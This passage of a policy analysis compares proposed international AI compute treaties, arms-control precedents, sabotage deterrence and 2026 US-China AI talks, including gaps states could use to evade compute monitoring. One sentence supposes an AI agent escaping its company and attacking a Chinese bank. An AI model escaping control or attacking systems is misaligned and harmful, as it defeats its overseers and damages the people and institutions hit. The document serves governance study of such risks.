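That still allows a lot of training. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train on about 340 billion tokens. By the earlier estimate, training such a model on everything that Alibaba allegedly collected from Claude would not even reach the reporting threshold. A developer could thus distil one existing model into another without telling the inspectors. The draft is designed to prevent new abilities and does much less to contain existing ones. No article requires states to guard existing weights,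 although the appendix lists better security among the preparatory steps.

Clusters of up to 16 H100s could stay outside the monitored sites. A cluster of 16 would need a week of efficient training to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so it is a poor way around the cap. It could more easily run a finished model. Its 1,280 gigabytes of memory are too little for Kimi K3's file but enough for the finished version of DeepSeek V4, which takes up roughly 800 gigabytes. The technical body could lower the limit, perhaps to eight chips, but it would then have to find many more chip owners.

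States that stayed out of the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, but they could rent monitored chips in member states. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military force. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

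Members would normally be free to sell chips to each other, as an incentive to join. The United States would give up most of its current controls on chip sales to China in exchange for the right to inspect how China uses the chips.

### A treaty with conditions

The second proposal would let large training runs continue under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier plans and recommends a "conditional treaty". Those plans start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The paper leaves the choice of threshold to national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

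These institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and risk management. If an institute judged the danger unacceptable, governments would have to make sure development paused. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each used. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

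Security audits directly address the threat of stolen weights, which MIRI's draft hardly does. Other dangerous industries already use such audits, so governments could introduce them before solving the harder problem of verifying each other's computations.

The authority to pause development is less secure than it looks, because it depends on the judgement of national institutes. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. In early 2025 China had no single official institute, only several organisations that did similar work. The tests are also immature, and the British institute has acknowledged that they cannot certify a model as safe. A government under pressure to keep up with a rival could easily judge the risk acceptable.

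| | MIRI's draft | Conditional treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large training runs | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Permitted unless audits find unacceptable risk; threshold left open |
| Existing weights | Use continues; further training above 10^23 FLOP banned | No specific rule; security audits could protect the copies that covered developers hold |
| Small clusters | No monitoring up to 16 H100s | No specific rule; cloud companies report their customers' use |
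| States outside | No chips or chipmaking machines; sabotage or force as a last resort | Trade and shared benefits as reasons to join |
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | National institutes, with governments enforcing their decisions |

The conditional treaty's recommended terms include no penalty for states outside it. The review describes a stronger option, in which members would restrict trade in AI products with states that did not meet common standards. That might persuade a country that exports AI services to meet the standards, but not one that was building a model for its own army.

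### What weapons inspectors could count

Both proposals borrow from arms control, where rival states have accepted intrusive inspections for decades. In each agreement, inspectors had something definite to count.

| Agreement | What inspectors counted | Who could demand an extra inspection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| START I, 1991 | Missiles, bombers and the warheads assigned to them | Either side, within agreed quotas |
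| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear material, at over 700 declared facilities | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though a state can refuse |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weapons, listed chemicals and 97 declared production facilities | Any member, unless three-quarters of the executive council objects |
| MIRI's draft | Clusters above 16 H100s and the work they do | Any member can ask, but the United States and China must both agree |

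The last column shows a weakness in MIRI's draft. The draft takes its challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected secret sites, from the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accused state can stop an inspection under the convention only if many other states vote against it, but the draft would let China and the United States each veto inspections on its own territory. Each could also block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement.

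The veto makes it safer for either government to join, because it removes much of the risk of being wrongly found in violation. But it also means the formal procedure works mainly against other countries. The two powers would have to rely on satellites, spies and informants to watch each other, and decide alone how to respond.

The right to demand an inspection is of little use if nobody is willing to invoke it. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. When the IAEA requested a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

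Nuclear power is the closest comparison for AI chips, because uranium has peaceful uses and inspectors have to check what a state does with it. The IAEA monitors nuclear sites with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, and inspectors could use the same equipment in data centres. But the compute needed for a given AI ability falls every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has barely changed in decades. Nuclear work also leaves traces that inspectors can find years later, such as particles of enriched uranium on a wall, whereas a developer can erase a data centre's memory within the 24 hours that MIRI's draft allows before an inspection.

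An even bigger difference is that weights can be copied. An inspector can detect a theft of plutonium because the owner's stock shrinks, but copying weights leaves no shortfall to find. Arms control is therefore a better model for controlling chips than for controlling weights.

Inspectors can watch a large data centre as a whole, so the number of AI chips is less of an obstacle to monitoring than it seems. Data centres already hold about 20 million of them, compared with the 6,000 warheads that START I let each side keep, but most are in relatively few large buildings.

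Earlier arms control treaties left out activities that governments could not reliably check. The 1963 test ban excluded underground nuclear explosions, which were then hard to detect from abroad. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. A first agreement on AI could similarly cover only the largest data centres.

Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, could take part in an international compute agreement without signing as a state. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States.

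### The case against a halt

Under MIRI's draft, people would lose many of the benefits of better AI. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses for industry and investors and the end of the American lead. They argue that people could keep today's models and that exemptions would allow specialised systems for medicine or driving. Those systems would not do everything a better general model could do in science. The case for the draft therefore depends on how likely human extinction is. The 10 per cent chance that Scher and colleagues use would justify giving up a great deal, but someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand could reasonably reject the draft. People would lose fewer benefits under the conditional treaty because it stops only models that fail an audit.

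A halt would also give governments new powers to track chips and question researchers. The paper replies that without an agreement, between one and ten people at a private company might control a superintelligence. That is a good argument against an uncontrolled race, but not against an agreement that shares power more widely. Under the draft, two governments would decide who may train a medium-sized model anywhere in the coalition. Adding other states to the council would reduce this concentration of power but make consensus harder to reach.

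The states with the best models worry most about espionage. Inspectors would see training code and data, and might learn enough to help their own country's developers. The draft requires their access to be supervised and logged, and forbids them to take data away, but an inspector could still remember a training method. The cap removes part of the problem, because nobody could lawfully train a new frontier model for inspectors to study. But the old frontier models would still be running on chips under foreign observation, and the technology for hiding their weights from inspectors is incomplete.

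The objection about secret sites is the most serious for the agreement's purpose. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably use buildings, heat and power lines to find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. The table uses their assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
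| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

A state that hid 1,000 chips could exceed the cap within two weeks but would need years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. This supports the claim that a secret frontier project would have to be large. But several hidden sites could share the work, and the starting inventory would be uncertain. The paper's estimate of the number of H100s smuggled into China ranges from 100,000 to 1 million, a difference large enough to supply 90 clusters of 10,000 chips.

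Inspections of declared facilities can miss secret ones. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA inspected its declared facilities. The agency later gained wider access to undeclared places and has used intelligence from member states. MIRI's draft adds protection and asylum for informants, which no nuclear treaty offers. A secret data centre needs engineers, builders and suppliers, so informants may be the best way to find one.

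### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain each other without any treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state which tried to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could escalate to bombing data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain by racing alone, so none would try it.

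A state can sabotage a rival's AI project without a signed agreement, inspectors or trust, and a frightened government might do so whether or not a theory recommended it. But sabotage, like an agreement, depends on detection, because the state has to discover the dangerous project in time and identify the right buildings. Without agreed limits, states also have to guess how much progress their rivals will tolerate. A government that expects an attack has reason to hide its data centres or finish its project sooner.

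The precedents are not very reassuring. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet program to wreck Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but China and the United States do, so a threat by either to bomb the other's data centres is less credible and more dangerous.

Sabotage also works better against training than against a finished model. Bombing a data centre destroys the chips, but a copy of the weights can survive on a few disks elsewhere. The attacker would have to find every copy, or destroy too many chips for the rival to run the model at a useful scale.

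MIRI's draft allows sabotage as a last resort, under certain rules. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting, stop once the danger had passed, and avoid using the attack to change a government or take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The rules would reduce misunderstandings about what triggers an attack, but a nuclear power that had just lost a data centre might retaliate anyway.

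Scher and colleagues also mention a less violent option than bombing, in which China and the United States install switches that let each permanently disable the other's large clusters. But a hacker who gained control of a switch could shut down a country's AI services, so each side would have to trust the switch's security as well as its rival.

### What governments have agreed

Governments have not agreed to limit AI. The wider international forums have so far produced mostly principles, voluntary commitments and scientific reports. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is legally binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no limit on compute. Governments have discussed safety at summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and UN members have promised an independent scientific panel. The panel could help states agree on the danger, which would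 make joint restraint look better to both players in the first table, but it cannot inspect data centres.

The talks between the United States and China matter more for compute, because no cap would work without both countries. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. When Xi Jinping came to Washington in September, the two governments set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

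A channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese bank, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit group, argues in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that the two governments need to get used to talking before a crisis happens.

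Chip controls were not on the agenda of the September talks between the US and China, and neither side accepted limits on AI development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. The planned channel belongs to the second stage of MIRI's sequence. That stage also includes notice of large training runs, which the two governments have not agreed to give.

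They were due to hold the next round of the dialogue by November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI. Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

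The meeting did produce one new understanding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or be monitored. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war and would not stop either country from training or copying a model.

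The American remote-access rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. China's Commerce Ministry said the new chip restrictions violated the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended a pause on its own export curbs for several minerals used in chipmaking. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an Institute for Progress forecast that, by the end of 2027, rented foreign data centres would supply almost a third of China's advanced computing power and smuggled chips another 7 per cent.

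These figures suggest a possible exchange, roughly the one in MIRI's draft, in which China would get the chips it wants and the United States would learn what China does with them. But American officials would have to give up an existing advantage in return for untested inspections, and Chinese officials would have to admit foreign inspectors while their own chip industry is growing. By early December neither government had publicly proposed such a deal. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later that month, and that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.
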